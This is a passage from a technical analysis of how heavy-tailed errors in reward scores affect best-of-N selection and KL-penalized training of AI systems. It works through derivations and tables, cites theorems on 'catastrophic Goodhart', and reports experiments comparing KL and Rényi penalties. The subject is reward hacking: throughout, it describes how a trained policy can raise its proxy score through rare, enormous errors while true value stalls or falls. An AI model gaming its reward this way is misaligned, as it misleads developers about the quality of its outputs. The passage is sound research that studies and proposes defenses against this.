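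Gantert and colleagues give an example in two dimensions. A random size R has P(R ≥ r) = exp(−√r). Each summand is (R, εR) or (εR, R) with equal probability, with ε < 1 fixed, and each coordinate has a random sign. A single summand can bring both coordinates of the sum to x only if R is at least about x/ε, which has probability roughly exp(−√(x/ε)). Two summands of size x, one for each coordinate, have probability roughly exp(−2√x). For large x, two jumps are therefore more likely than one if ε < 1/4.

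The full minimization gives a slightly lower value, because each jump also adds a little to the other coordinate. Two jumps of size x/(1 + ε) are enough. Their negative log-probability is about 2√(x/(1 + ε)), which is lower than that of one jump whenever ε < 1/3. With ε = 1/9, it is about 1.9√x for two jumps and 3√x for one. The largest summand then supplies 90% of one coordinate and 10% of the other, so its share must be computed separately for each coordinate.

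When the coordinates of a multivariate Weibull distribution are exposed to a common shock, one vector typically produces the whole deviation, with no need for a second jump. The multivariate problem remains open at the crossover scale.

### Capped summands

Now suppose that no summand can exceed a cap L, as when a developer clips each component of a reward. An excess well beyond L then needs several jumps, a collective shift, or both. With m jumps to the cap, the leading cost is

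m·q·L^α + (x − mL)²/(2nσ²).

Let y be the part of the excess that still falls to the collective shift. One more jump to the cap lowers the total cost if

y > L/2 + nσ²·q·L^{α−1}.

So the capped jumps accumulate until the remainder falls below this level. The table applies this rule to the running example with n = 100 and x = 2,191 (20 standard deviations).

| Cap | Jumps | Left to the collective shift | Cost in nats |
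|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 (of size 2,059) | 132 | 46.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 191 | 64.8 |
| 500 | 3 | 691 | 87.0 |
| 200 | 7 | 791 | 125.1 |

These negative log-probabilities are only leading-order. At n = 100, counting the ways to choose which summands jump lowers them by 12 nats for three jumps and by 23 for seven, so the most likely number of jumps is less certain than it appears from the table.

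Once several summands are at the cap, the collective part stays roughly constant, and each further L of excess adds q·L^α to the negative log-probability. Because the cap prevents one summand from taking all the excess, the negative log-probability then grows linearly in x, at a rate of q·L^{α−1} per unit, as it would for an exponential tail.

Far above the crossover scale, if each summand is capped at L = εx, the sum needs about 1/ε jumps to reach an excess of x. Together, these jumps have a negative log-probability of about q·x^α/ε^{1−α}. Gantert and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form on the negative log-probability, up to a constant, for sums in which every summand stays below εx. For α = 1/2, capping each summand at a tenth of the excess multiplies the negative log-probability by about 3.2.

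### Unequal scales

When summands have different scales, both a collective deviation and a single jump favor the larger-scale ones, but to different degrees. Write the i-th summand as wᵢYᵢ, where the Yᵢ all have the same distribution. A collective deviation uses the same λ for every summand, so each shifts in proportion to its variance, and doubling the scale quadruples the shift. A jump of size z in component i has negative log-probability q·(z/wᵢ)^α to leading order, so the jump is most likely to occur in the component with the largest scale, as in the weighted sums discussed earlier.

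Small differences in scale can greatly affect which component makes the jump. Suppose 99 components come from the running example and a hundredth has its scale multiplied by 1.2. The hundredth is about half as likely to make a jump of 2,191 as the other 99 combined. If its scale is doubled instead, it is about 6,500 times as likely as the other 99 combined. When the exponents differ too, the component with the smallest α makes the jump once x is large enough. Someone who knows the scales can therefore often predict which summand makes the jump.

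### A shared cause

When summands are dependent, the largest summand's share of the total can stop indicating how improbable that total is. Suppose the same random amount F is added to all 100 summands of the running example, where F has the distribution of one summand divided by 10. The correlation between any two summands is only one per cent. But F enters the total a hundred times, so F needs to be only about 22 to produce an excess of 2,191, and the negative log-probability of that is just under 15 nats. Without F, the negative log-probability of a single jump that produces the same excess is 46 nats.

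In such a total, every summand is raised by about two of its standard deviations, and the largest contributes around 3% of the excess. That share alone would class the deviation as collective, but the negative log of its probability grows like x^α, not x². A small largest share therefore rules out a dominant summand, but a single cause affecting many summands may still account for most of the excess.

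The summands can also share a random factor. If each is R·Yᵢ, where the common R has a stretched-exponential tail with the same α, a large R makes many summands large, some positive and some negative. The sum is then most likely to become large through a combination of a large R and a modest collective shift of the Yᵢ. For deviations proportional to n, the negative log-probability of this combination grows like n^{α/(2+α)}, far more slowly than the n^α for a single jump.

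Dependence between neighboring terms causes a milder version of the problem. In the chaotic sequences that Defaveri and Smith studied, a run of about N^{1/3} consecutive terms acts as the jump, so the largest single term accounts for a vanishing share of the excess even above the transition. For these sequences, the diagnostic works only if one adds up the terms in each run and then looks for the largest sum.

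## How much true value survives selection on a score with such errors

Suppose a developer scores each output of an AI system by adding up n component scores, and every component contributes an error. The score of an output is then

U = V + X₁ + … + Xₙ,

where V is its total true value and the Xᵢ are the errors. If the developer keeps only outputs with U ≥ x, how large is V among them on average? A high score can come from a high V, from small shifts in many errors, or from one enormous error.

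We assume that the errors add to the true value V rather than, for example, multiplying it, that they are independent of V and of each other, and that V is Gaussian with mean 0 as far out as the selection pushes it. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

Because the errors are independent of the true value V, selecting on the score never gives a lower average V than picking an output at random. If we fix the errors at any values, the condition U ≥ x only sets a lower limit on V, which cannot reduce V's average.

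### What happens in the limit

The two threshold theorems of Kwa and colleagues, introduced earlier, both concern a single error X independent of V. The first requires that V has a finite mean, that X is subexponential, and that V has a lighter upper tail in the sense that

t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. The theorem also covers our model for any fixed n, because a sum of n independent stretched-exponential errors is still subexponential and a Gaussian tail is far lighter than the tail of that sum.

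For the proof, they note that selection multiplies the probability of each value v of V by a factor proportional to P(X > t − v)/P(X > t). They then divide the possible values with a slowly growing function h(t):

- For v between −h and h, the factor is close to 1, so selection leaves this part of the distribution almost unchanged.
- Values below −h are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
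- For v between h and t − h, both V and X would have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than X being large alone.
- Above t − h, V would have to supply nearly the whole score, and its tail is too light for that.

For stretched exponentials, the factor at v is about exp(αq·t^{α−1}·v). It stays close to 1 only while v is much smaller than t^{1−α}/(αq), so the limit is accurate only when this threshold is far above the typical size of V.

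The second theorem concerns errors so light-tailed that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, as it does for a Gaussian. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | X + V > t] then grows without limit. For any level c, an output with V below c needs an error at least one unit larger than an output with V above c + 1 needs to reach the same score. At high thresholds, the larger error is far less likely than the smaller one, so outputs with V below c almost disappear from the selection.

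Exponential errors fall between the two theorems because the ratio then tends to a constant between 0 and 1. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) treats all three cases for a bounded V and errors with density proportional to exp(−|t|^α). At extreme scores, the expected true value approaches its maximum for α > 1, levels off between the mean and the maximum for α = 1, and returns to the mean for α < 1.

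Their explanation is that each extra unit of true value V reduces the error needed to reach a given score by one unit. At score x, this raises the error's log-density by about αq·x^{α−1} nats, the slope of its negative log-density. The slope grows with x when α > 1, so only the highest true values remain plausible, but it shrinks to zero when α < 1, so an extreme score carries no information about V.

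### Before the limit: a rise, a drop and a slow decline

These theorems give the limit but don't show how it is approached. The calculation below is our own and holds only to leading order. It applies the log-probability estimate for a combined deviation to a score that also contains V.

Let v be the part of the score that comes from V, y the part from small shifts in the errors, and z the size of one large error. The cost of this combination is

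v²/(2·Var(V)) + y²/(2nσ²) + q·z^α, with v + y + z = x.

For a given z, the first two terms are smallest when V and the small shifts divide x − z in proportion to their variances. Write s² = Var(V) + nσ² for the variance of the whole score. The cost becomes (x − z)²/(2s²) + q·z^α, which is the earlier formula with s² in place of nσ². The transition is therefore at

x_c = (2−α)/(2(1−α)) · (2(1−α)·q·s²)^{1/(2−α)},

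and the expected true value is V's share of whatever the large error leaves over:

E[V] ≈ (x − z)·Var(V)/s².

Below x_c there is no large error, and E[V] rises in proportion to the score, as x·Var(V)/s². At x_c one large error abruptly takes over part of the excess. Brosset and colleagues give the fraction that remains for the collective part at that point, which is α/(2−α) in our notation, so E[V] drops to α/(2−α) of its previous value. For α = 0.25 only a seventh is left, for α = 0.5 a third, and for α = 0.9 about 82%. Above x_c, the condition for the best jump gives

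E[V] ≈ Var(V)·αq·z^{α−1},

which approaches Var(V)·αq·x^{α−1} as x grows. Gui and colleagues' argument leads to the same expression, because a small slope shifts the mean of V by Var(V) times that slope.

In the running example with n = 100 and Var(V) = 4,000, the errors have a total variance of 12,000. So s² = 16,000, and true value accounts for a quarter of the score's variance. The correlation between U and V is 0.5.

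| Score x | Standard deviations of the score | Cost in nats | Largest error | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.2 | 5.0 | ordinary | 100 |
| 800 | 6.3 | 20.0 | ordinary | 200 |
| 952, just below x_c | 7.5 | 28.3 | ordinary | 238 |
| 952, just above x_c | 7.5 | 28.3 | 635 | 79 |
| 2,000 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 1,812 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 99.8 | 9,920 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 791 | 316 | 99,975 | 6 |

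At the transition, expected V falls from 3.8 standard deviations above its mean to 1.3. As the score rises further, expected V approaches the mean very slowly. At a score of 10,000, V is still a third of a standard deviation above its mean on average, although it makes up only 0.2% of the score.

The table also shows how far from its mean V has to stay Gaussian, which is about four standard deviations for n = 100. If we multiply both n and Var(V) by 10,000, the distance grows to more than 17 standard deviations, which is a much stronger assumption. If V had an upper bound, for example, it would level off as the score rose, and the errors would have to supply the rest of the score.

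A more accurate score postpones the drop but doesn't prevent it. With Var(V) = 120,000, ten times the variance of the errors, the correlation between score and true value is 0.95. The transition then occurs at a score of about 3,890, where the negative log probability of reaching the score is 57 nats, and expected V falls from about 3,500 to 1,200. It again falls to one third of its previous value, because that factor depends only on α.

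Gui and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with a uniformly distributed V and a single error from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails. When the t-distribution had six or fewer degrees of freedom, and so heavier tails, the true value of the selected output rose and then fell at all six correlations they tried, from 0.5 to 0.95. Higher correlations shifted the fall and made it smaller.

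### How a finite number of errors smooths the drop

The drop in expected V, like the corner in the rate function, is abrupt only in the limit of infinite n. For finite n, expected V is an average over outputs with and without a large error, and the proportion with a large error rises gradually as x increases.

With n = 1,000,000 and Var(V) = 40,000,000, the leading-order transition is at a score of about 442,000. Including the prefactors, we estimate that the groups with and without a large error are equally common at about 430,000. The share with a large error rises from 10% to 90% over roughly 2,500 units of score, a fifth of the score's standard deviation. Expected V still drops steeply over this range, from about 100,000 to 45,000.

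With n = 100 it is not. For Gaussian V there is an exact identity, a version of what statisticians call Tweedie's formula. If p is the density of the score, then

E[V | U = x] = −Var(V) · d/dx ln p(x).

The expected true value at a given score is V's variance times the slope of the score's negative log-density. At the corner in the rate function, the slope drops to α/(2−α) of its previous value, so E[V] drops by the same factor.

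The identity also gives the average of E[V | U = x] over a range of scores, using only the density at the two ends. In the example with n = 100, the density is about e^{−5.7} at a score of 0 and, by the jump formula with its prefactors, about e^{−24.8} at a score of 952. The average between these scores is therefore 4,000 × 19.1/952, or about 80. If E[V | U = x] rose linearly from 0 to 238 over this range, the average would be 119.

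If a curve with an average of 80 rose along x/4 and then fell at once to 80, it would have to turn at a height of 160. A smooth curve has to peak lower. With a hundred errors, expected V therefore never comes near 238, and the curve has a broad hump, with its peak at a lower score, instead of a cliff at 952.

### From thresholds to best-of-N

Developers who sample usually rely on best-of-N and not on a fixed threshold. Gui and colleagues write the expected true value of the winner as

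V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^{N−1} du,

where Q(u) is the average true value of outputs whose score lies at quantile u. The weight N·u^{N−1} is concentrated in roughly the top 1/N of scores. With N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top one per cent.

Best-of-N therefore reaches events with a probability of about 1/N, which cost about ln N nats. The same number appears as a KL divergence. Keeping only the top 1/N of outputs moves the distribution by exactly ln N nats. For best-of-N, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove an upper bound of

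ln N − (N − 1)/N,

about one nat less. Earlier work had treated this formula as exact. It is nearly exact if no single output has a probability close to 1/N² or more, so that the N candidates are almost always different. Otherwise the true divergence can be far smaller. With only two equally likely outputs, for example, it never exceeds ln 2, however large N is.

The next table gives the N at which best-of-N reaches the transition score in the running example, with Var(V) = 40n throughout. The last column uses the jump formula, including its prefactors.

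| n | Transition score | Leading cost in nats | N from the leading cost | N with prefactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 205 | 13.2 | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10³ |
| 100 | 952 | 28.3 | 2 × 10¹² | 10⁹ |
| 10,000 | 20,520 | 131.6 | 10⁵⁷ | 10⁵¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 442,084 | 610.7 | 10²⁶⁵ | 10²⁵⁷ |

The prefactors make the transition come earlier because any of the n errors can be the large one, its size can vary around the optimum, and the exact tail of an error is higher than exp(−√x). At n = 100 they reduce the number of candidates N needed to reach the transition by more than seven nats, a factor of almost two thousand. The turning point of the smoothed curve lies at a lower score, so reaching it takes even fewer candidates. The first row is only a rough guide, because ten errors are too few for the Gaussian approximation.

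Best-of-N sampling can easily go past the point where more selection stops helping if the score has only a handful of errors, but no feasible amount of sampling reaches that point with ten thousand independent errors of this kind. Expected V then still rises with the score. This limit doesn't apply to training against the score under a KL penalty, because training doesn't have to find high-scoring outputs by independent draws from the base distribution.

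Gui and colleagues show that, with independent errors, more candidates can reduce the true value only if the error's log-density is not concave. In the extreme case of a single error from the running example, the log-density −√|x| is convex everywhere to the right of zero, so the true value can start to fall almost as soon as candidates are added. The sum of a hundred such errors is close to Gaussian in the middle, which protects moderate selection from this decline.

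Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with a single error term, for N up to 65,536. V was Gaussian or t-distributed, with a standard deviation twice that of the error (except with Lévy errors, whose variance is infinite). With Gaussian errors, V rose over the whole range of N. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it peaked at an N of about 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations, and at around 100,000 in the sixth. With Lévy errors, selection barely improved V. None of these errors was a stretched exponential, but the lognormal is similar, with a heavier tail.

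### How slow the decline is

Far above the transition, the winner's score is roughly the size of its largest error, about (ln N/q)^{1/α} to leading order. Substituting this into the formula for the decline gives

E[V] ≈ Var(V)·α·q^{1/α}·(ln N)^{−(1−α)/α}.

For α = 1/2, expected V is inversely proportional to ln N, so halving it requires squaring the number of candidates, N. In the example with n = 100, expected V is about 80 at a billion candidates and falls to 40 only after N grows by another factor of a few billion. The return to baseline in Kwa and colleagues' first theorem therefore matters little in practice here. A developer would notice instead that expected V stops rising and most of the additional sampling is wasted.

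Gui and colleagues prove that measuring true value at moderate N can't, in general, show whether it will fall at larger N. For any curve measured up to some largest N, there is another that is practically the same up to that point but later falls back to the average of V over all outputs. The two cases can differ only in the highest-scoring outputs, in a fraction much smaller than 1/N. If a mixture of errors contains even a tiny heavy-tailed component, that component eventually dominates the top scores, and making it rarer only delays the fall.

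Nor does a rise followed by a fall prove that the errors are heavy-tailed. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider answers that are either correct or incorrect, with Gaussian scores in both groups. If correct answers have the higher mean μ_c but incorrect ones the larger standard deviation σ_w, selection helps at first and then hurts. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at around

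N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the difference in means is four times the difference in standard deviations, this is e⁸, or about 3,000. Unlike in our model, the error's spread here depends on whether the answer is correct, and the probability of selecting a correct answer eventually falls to zero instead of returning to its starting value.

### A bound on the score is not a bound on the value

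Heavier tails also let the score itself rise faster. In the running example, a single error exceeds about 72 once in a thousand draws and about 254, 3.5 times as high, once in a million. For a Gaussian variable the ratio is only about 1.5. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected maximum of N sub-Weibull variables grows at most like (ln N)^{1/α}. The exponent cannot be lowered, because independent variables with exactly this kind of tail attain it.

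They use related tools to limit what best-of-N can do to the score. Their theorem measures the change in the output distribution by the *Rényi divergence*, a relative of the KL divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Under a structural assumption linking outputs to their scores, the Rényi divergence of order γ > 1 between best-of-N and the base distribution is at most

ln(N^γ / (γ(N − 1) + 1)) / (γ − 1).

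For γ = 2 and N = 1,000 this is 6.2 nats, a little less than ln N = 6.9. If the score is sub-Weibull with exponent α and scale C, the expected score then rises by at most

C·(2^{1/α}·(D + k)^{1/α} + 2),

where D is the Rényi divergence and k depends only on γ and α. For large N the bound grows like (ln N)^{1/α}.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart behavior when rewards are sub-Weibull. They mean a score that rises without limit while the divergence stays small, which their theorem rules out for best-of-N. But Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a true value that falls back to its baseline, and the theorem's bound on the expected score allows this. In our model, the expected score satisfies the bound at every N, while expected V rises, falls and slowly returns to zero.

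No bound of this form can guarantee that V survives selection, because the bound depends only on the distribution of the score. If we swap the labels, so that the Gaussian part is the error and the stretched-exponential sum is the true value, the distribution and the bound stay the same. But almost all of the gain from extreme selection, which was error under the original labels, is now true value.

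## What a KL penalty does when errors have stretched-exponential tails

Selecting outputs above a threshold keeps only outputs with high scores. Training under a KL penalty is less strict, because its objective depends on the score only through the average:

E_P[U] − τ·D(P‖Q).

Here Q is the base model's distribution of outputs and P is the trained model's. The penalty weight τ is the increase in score needed to justify one nat of KL divergence.

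A model can raise its average score by shifting all its outputs a little or by occasionally producing an enormous error. In the running example, the base model produces an error of 10,000 with a probability of roughly e^{−100}. If the trained model makes such an error once in every thousand outputs, its average score rises by 10, while its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.09 nats.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with imperfect automatic checkers, points out that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty doesn't limit the average score either.

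### A high average at almost no KL divergence

Theorem 1 in Kwa and colleagues' paper covers any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite mean. It states that some other distribution has a mean as large as one likes and a KL divergence from the base as small as one likes. The proof constructs one. Choose a size t, raise the probability of an error above t to g/t, and scale down all other probabilities to compensate. The mean rises by about g or more, and for large t the KL divergence is at most about

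(g/t)·(−ln P(X > t)).

For a heavy tail, −ln P(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so this quantity tends to zero as t grows. For a stretched exponential, this quantity equals g·q·t^{α−1}.

Dey and Juneja (2012), in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, had found the same effect in finance. They wanted to make the mean of a returns model match an expert's view while changing the model as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Exponential reweighting cannot do this for a power-law model, so they cut the distribution off at a level M and reweighted the rest by exp(λx), choosing λ to give the required mean. As M grows, both λ and the KL divergence tend to zero.

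A distribution can have a finite KL divergence from the base and still have an infinite mean. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that the divergence from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution is finite whenever the average of X^α is finite and a mild regularity condition holds. For α = 1/2, a power law whose tail falls like x^{−3/4} meets these conditions, although its mean is infinite. If a fraction ε of the outputs comes from this power law and the rest from the base, the divergence is at most ε times as large, but the mean is still infinite. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum, however large τ is.

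Light tails rule this out. For any λ > 0 at which E_Q[exp(λX)] is finite,

E_P[X] ≤ (D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[exp(λX)]) / λ.

A limit on the KL divergence D then also limits the mean. If the base mean is zero, we can let λ shrink like √D, and the bound tends to zero as D does. This is Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 2. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the best λ gives a bound of σ·√(2D).

### How slowly the price falls

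Raising the average score through rare errors of size t takes q·t^{α−1} nats of KL per unit of score. This ratio is the error's negative log-probability under the base distribution, q·t^α, divided by its size. It falls towards zero as t grows, but very slowly if α is close to 1. With q = 1, reducing the ratio to p requires errors of size p^{−1/(1−α)}, whose negative log-probability is p^{−α/(1−α)} nats.

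| Tail | Error size for a price of 0.1 | Its base cost in nats | Base cost for a price of 0.01 | Lowest price if the base cost is at most 10,000 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| α = 0.75 | 10⁴ | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 0.046 |
| α = 0.9 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 0.36 |
| Power law, P(X > t) = t^{−3} | 150 | 15 | 23 | below 10^{−1,400} |

(A unit of score is a different fraction of a standard deviation in each row, which affects the entries but not the pattern.)

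An error with a negative log-probability of 10 nats under the base model is common enough that training could easily come across it by chance. An error at 1,000 nats is far too rare to find by random sampling, although texts that improbable certainly exist. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 has a negative log-probability of about 10,400 nats under the uniform distribution, and the average for such texts is at least as high under any other language model.

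An output would need about a hundred million random tokens to reach a surprisal of a billion nats under the base model. The theorem holds for every α below 1, but for α = 0.9 the errors it relies on require outputs far longer than usual. For a power law, outputs of ordinary length are enough, because the surprisal grows only like the logarithm of the error's size.

### From scores to language models

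A language model writes one token at a time, and the KL penalty applies at each token. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 3 extends the result to this setting, provided that the score depends only on the finished text. The proof multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its score, so the divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of scores. A model can reproduce the new distribution by picking each token with the right conditional probability, and the divergences at the individual tokens add up to the divergence for the whole text.

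Suppose the true value V is light-tailed and the errors make the score heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the base model. The bound for light tails, applied to V, shows that their average true value cannot be noticeably higher than the base model's. This holds even if V and the errors are not independent.

Independence does matter for the positive result, Theorem 4. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper bound, the average V of the optimal policy grows without limit as τ tends to zero. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(λU), with λ = 1/τ. Since exp(λU) = exp(λV)·exp(λX), independence means that V changes exactly as it would if there were no errors. (This requires E[exp(λU)] to be finite for arbitrarily large λ, which is true for Gaussian errors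 but not for exponential ones.)

Even light-tailed errors can limit how far optimization raises the true value if the errors depend on that value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is a standard Gaussian variable, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. When τ is small, the factor exp(λU) gives so much weight to large errors that nearly all outputs have V between −1 and 1. Further optimization cannot push the average V above 1.

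### When errors have a maximum size

Real errors have a maximum, because outputs have a limited length or a developer clips each component of the score. Our own leading-order calculation below shows what the best policy does if no single error can exceed t.

With a cap, the reweighting by exp(λU) exists again. Leave V aside for the moment and consider only the n errors. As in the calculation of the collective cost, a small λ raises their total by g = nσ²λ on average, at a KL divergence of g²/(2nσ²). The last unit of this collective shift therefore costs g/(nσ²) = λ nats, and the next unit costs slightly more. Rare errors at the cap cost q·t^{α−1} nats per unit regardless of how much they have already contributed, and smaller rare errors cost more. The best policy therefore relies on small shifts until the two prices are equal, at an average gain of

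g = nσ²·q·t^{α−1}.

Any further gain comes from producing errors of size t more often. The KL divergence at the changeover is ½·nσ²·q²·t^{2α−2}.

In the running example with n = 100 and t = 10,000, raising the average through rare errors takes 0.01 nats of KL divergence per unit of gain. Under a KL budget, rare errors become the more efficient source of further gain once the average gain reaches 120, about 1.1 standard deviations of the sum, where the KL divergence is 0.6 nats. With threshold selection on the same sum, a single jump becomes likelier than many small deviations only at 786, and keeping only the outputs above that threshold takes a KL divergence of 25.8 nats, more than forty times as much.

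With a budget of 25.8 nats, the best policy reaches an average gain of about 2,640, and about a quarter of its outputs contain an error of 10,000. Small shifts alone would give an average gain of only 787 with the same budget.

Finite-size corrections change little here. With the exact tail and all hundred possible positions of the large error included, the KL divergence per unit of gain is about 0.009, and rare errors start to dominate at a gain of about 110.

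Suppose the reward also includes a true value V, an independent Gaussian with variance 4,000, as in the earlier example of threshold selection. The average of V under the reweighting is λ·Var(V). As the KL budget grows, λ rises to about q·t^{α−1} and then almost stops, because the rest of the budget goes into making rare errors more likely. The average true value therefore levels off at Var(V)·q·t^{α−1}.

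| Largest possible error t | Price in nats per unit | Gain from errors at the changeover | KL divergence from the errors | Level at which average V stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 379 | 6 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 120 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 38 | 0.06 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 12 | 0.006 | 4 |

Under threshold selection, average V reached 238 at leading order before it dropped. Under a KL budget with t = 10,000, it stops rising at 40 and never drops. When threshold selection produces errors of size t, average V is about 20, lower by the factor α = 1/2. The factor appears because average V under threshold selection depends on how fast the negative log-probability of a large error grows with its size, which is αq·t^{α−1} per unit, while under a KL budget it depends on the error's total negative log-probability divided by its size.

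In the same calculation, clipping at 1,000 instead of 10,000 roughly triples the level at which V stops rising. But clipping can do harm when the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent. If its developer clipped the profits, the agent would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### A KL budget and a fixed penalty weight

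The plateau in V assumes a fixed KL budget, which is roughly what developers get when they adjust τ during training to keep the divergence near a target. If τ is fixed instead, the capped model's behavior depends on how τ compares with t^{1−α}/q, which is 100 in the example. When τ is well above this value, a rare huge error would add more penalty than reward, so the policy makes only small shifts. When τ is well below it, each additional huge error adds more reward than penalty, so at the optimum nearly all hundred components sit at the cap, with a KL divergence of about 10,000 nats.

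Even there, the average of V is Var(V)/τ, because V is independent of the errors. With a fixed weight, V can therefore keep rising as τ falls, but the outputs will contain enormous errors. This result no longer applies if such errors reduce the true value, as one would expect in practice.

Kwa and colleagues make a similar distinction informally. They expect training with a fixed penalty weight to be more likely to drive both the score and the KL divergence very high than to find a policy with almost no divergence. For a fixed KL target, they consider a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the score, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the score is high, giving up quality lowers it only slightly and leaves more KL divergence for extreme exploits, so they think average true value probably ends up near its baseline. In the capped model, average true value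 stays above the baseline by an amount that shrinks as the largest possible error grows.

None of these results determines which policy a training run finds. An optimum that relies on outputs the model never samples may not affect training.

### Penalties that make rare errors expensive

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of KL divergence with an example. They draw N independent Weibull variables with P(X ≥ x) = exp(−x^α), then pick the largest with probability c/ln N and otherwise pick one at random. The *mutual information* between the choice and the data, which is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the one they would have if independent, stays bounded as N grows, but the expected value of the chosen variable grows at least like (ln N)^{1/α−1}.

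For α = 1/2 and c = 1, increasing the number of variables from a million to a trillion raises the mutual information only from 0.74 to 0.84 nats, but it raises the average excess of the chosen variable over its mean from 15 to 29. As in the theorem about KL divergence, choosing an extreme value in rare cases raises the average a lot and the divergence very little.

They propose limiting the Rényi divergence of order γ > 1 instead. In the running example, a policy that produces an error of 10,000 in one output per thousand has a KL divergence of only 0.09 nats, but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 86 nats. If the order-2 divergence were limited to one nat, the probability of this error would be below 10^{−21}, so it would add almost nothing to the average.

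Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound on the expected score, described earlier for best-of-N, holds for every policy with a given Rényi divergence. They also derive the optimal policy for a given divergence budget. This policy drops every output below some score u₀ and weights the others by (U − u₀)^{1/(γ−1)}, unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. The weight grows like a power of the score, so its average is finite for stretched-exponential tails, whereas the average of exp(λU) is infinite.

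The guarantee holds only under a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence. If a policy produces only outputs with an error above t, its Rényi divergence is q·t^α nats at every order, and its average score is at least about t higher. For any fixed penalty weight τ, the gain minus the penalty, t − τ·q·t^α, grows without limit as t increases, because α < 1. With uncapped errors, a Rényi penalty of fixed weight therefore has no optimal policy either. But a policy can no longer start by making rare, large errors slightly more likely at little penalty, so gradual training may never reach the policies that produce only such errors.

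The *chi-squared divergence* χ² = E_Q[(P/Q)²] − 1 avoids this problem. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), so χ² grows exponentially with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_P[X] − E_Q[X] ≤ σ_X·√χ²,

where σ_X is the standard deviation of the total error under the base model. This requires only a finite variance, and the error may depend on V. In the running example, the errors can raise the score by at most 110·√χ². With a fixed weight on χ², the part of the objective that comes from the errors is bounded.

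In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training uses a chi-squared penalty. They assume that proxy and true reward are correlated under the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty can be. Their penalty compares the states and actions that the trained and base policies encounter, not only the actions they choose in each state. In tests on traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and language model training, chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties and often gave a higher true reward.

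Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar recommendation for a different reason. They assume bounded rewards, so heavy tails play no role. Instead, the reward is inaccurate for outputs that the preference data hardly cover, and a KL penalty is too weak to keep a model away from those outputs. Their method adds a chi-squared term by changing one line of a standard algorithm that trains directly on preference pairs. The data must cover the policy one wants to match, but not every possible policy.

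Stronger penalties also restrict harmless changes. For example, for a small collective shift of Gaussian variables, the Rényi divergence of order γ is γ times the KL divergence. Kruse and colleagues consider Rényi-type divergences too strict for moderately heavy tails, because a ball around a Weibull distribution then contains no distribution with a qualitatively heavier tail. They design an intermediate divergence using a function that is roughly y·(ln y)^{θ/α}, with θ > 1, when the ratio y = P/Q is large. The penalty per unit of error from rare errors of size t then grows like t^{θ−1}. Zhang and colleagues' proofs use a similar function with θ = 1, which makes this penalty the same for errors of every size.

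### Training with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two penalties in training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on dialogues and then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, supplied the proxy score. A stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the "gold" score, which they used only for evaluation. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and evaluated on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

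Since common reward models usually appear light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by replacing each proxy score r with sign(r)·|r|^κ, for κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10. If r has Gaussian-like tails, the last three settings give stretched-exponential tails with α = 2/κ, or 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. They used a KL penalty and Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, each with a weight of 1.

Under the KL penalty with κ above 1, the proxy score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Under the Rényi penalties, the gold score typically rose and leveled off, and higher proxy scores came with higher gold scores throughout the observed range. Zhang and colleagues report the same contrast in another experiment, where the extreme scores came from flaws in a reward model rather than a transformation.

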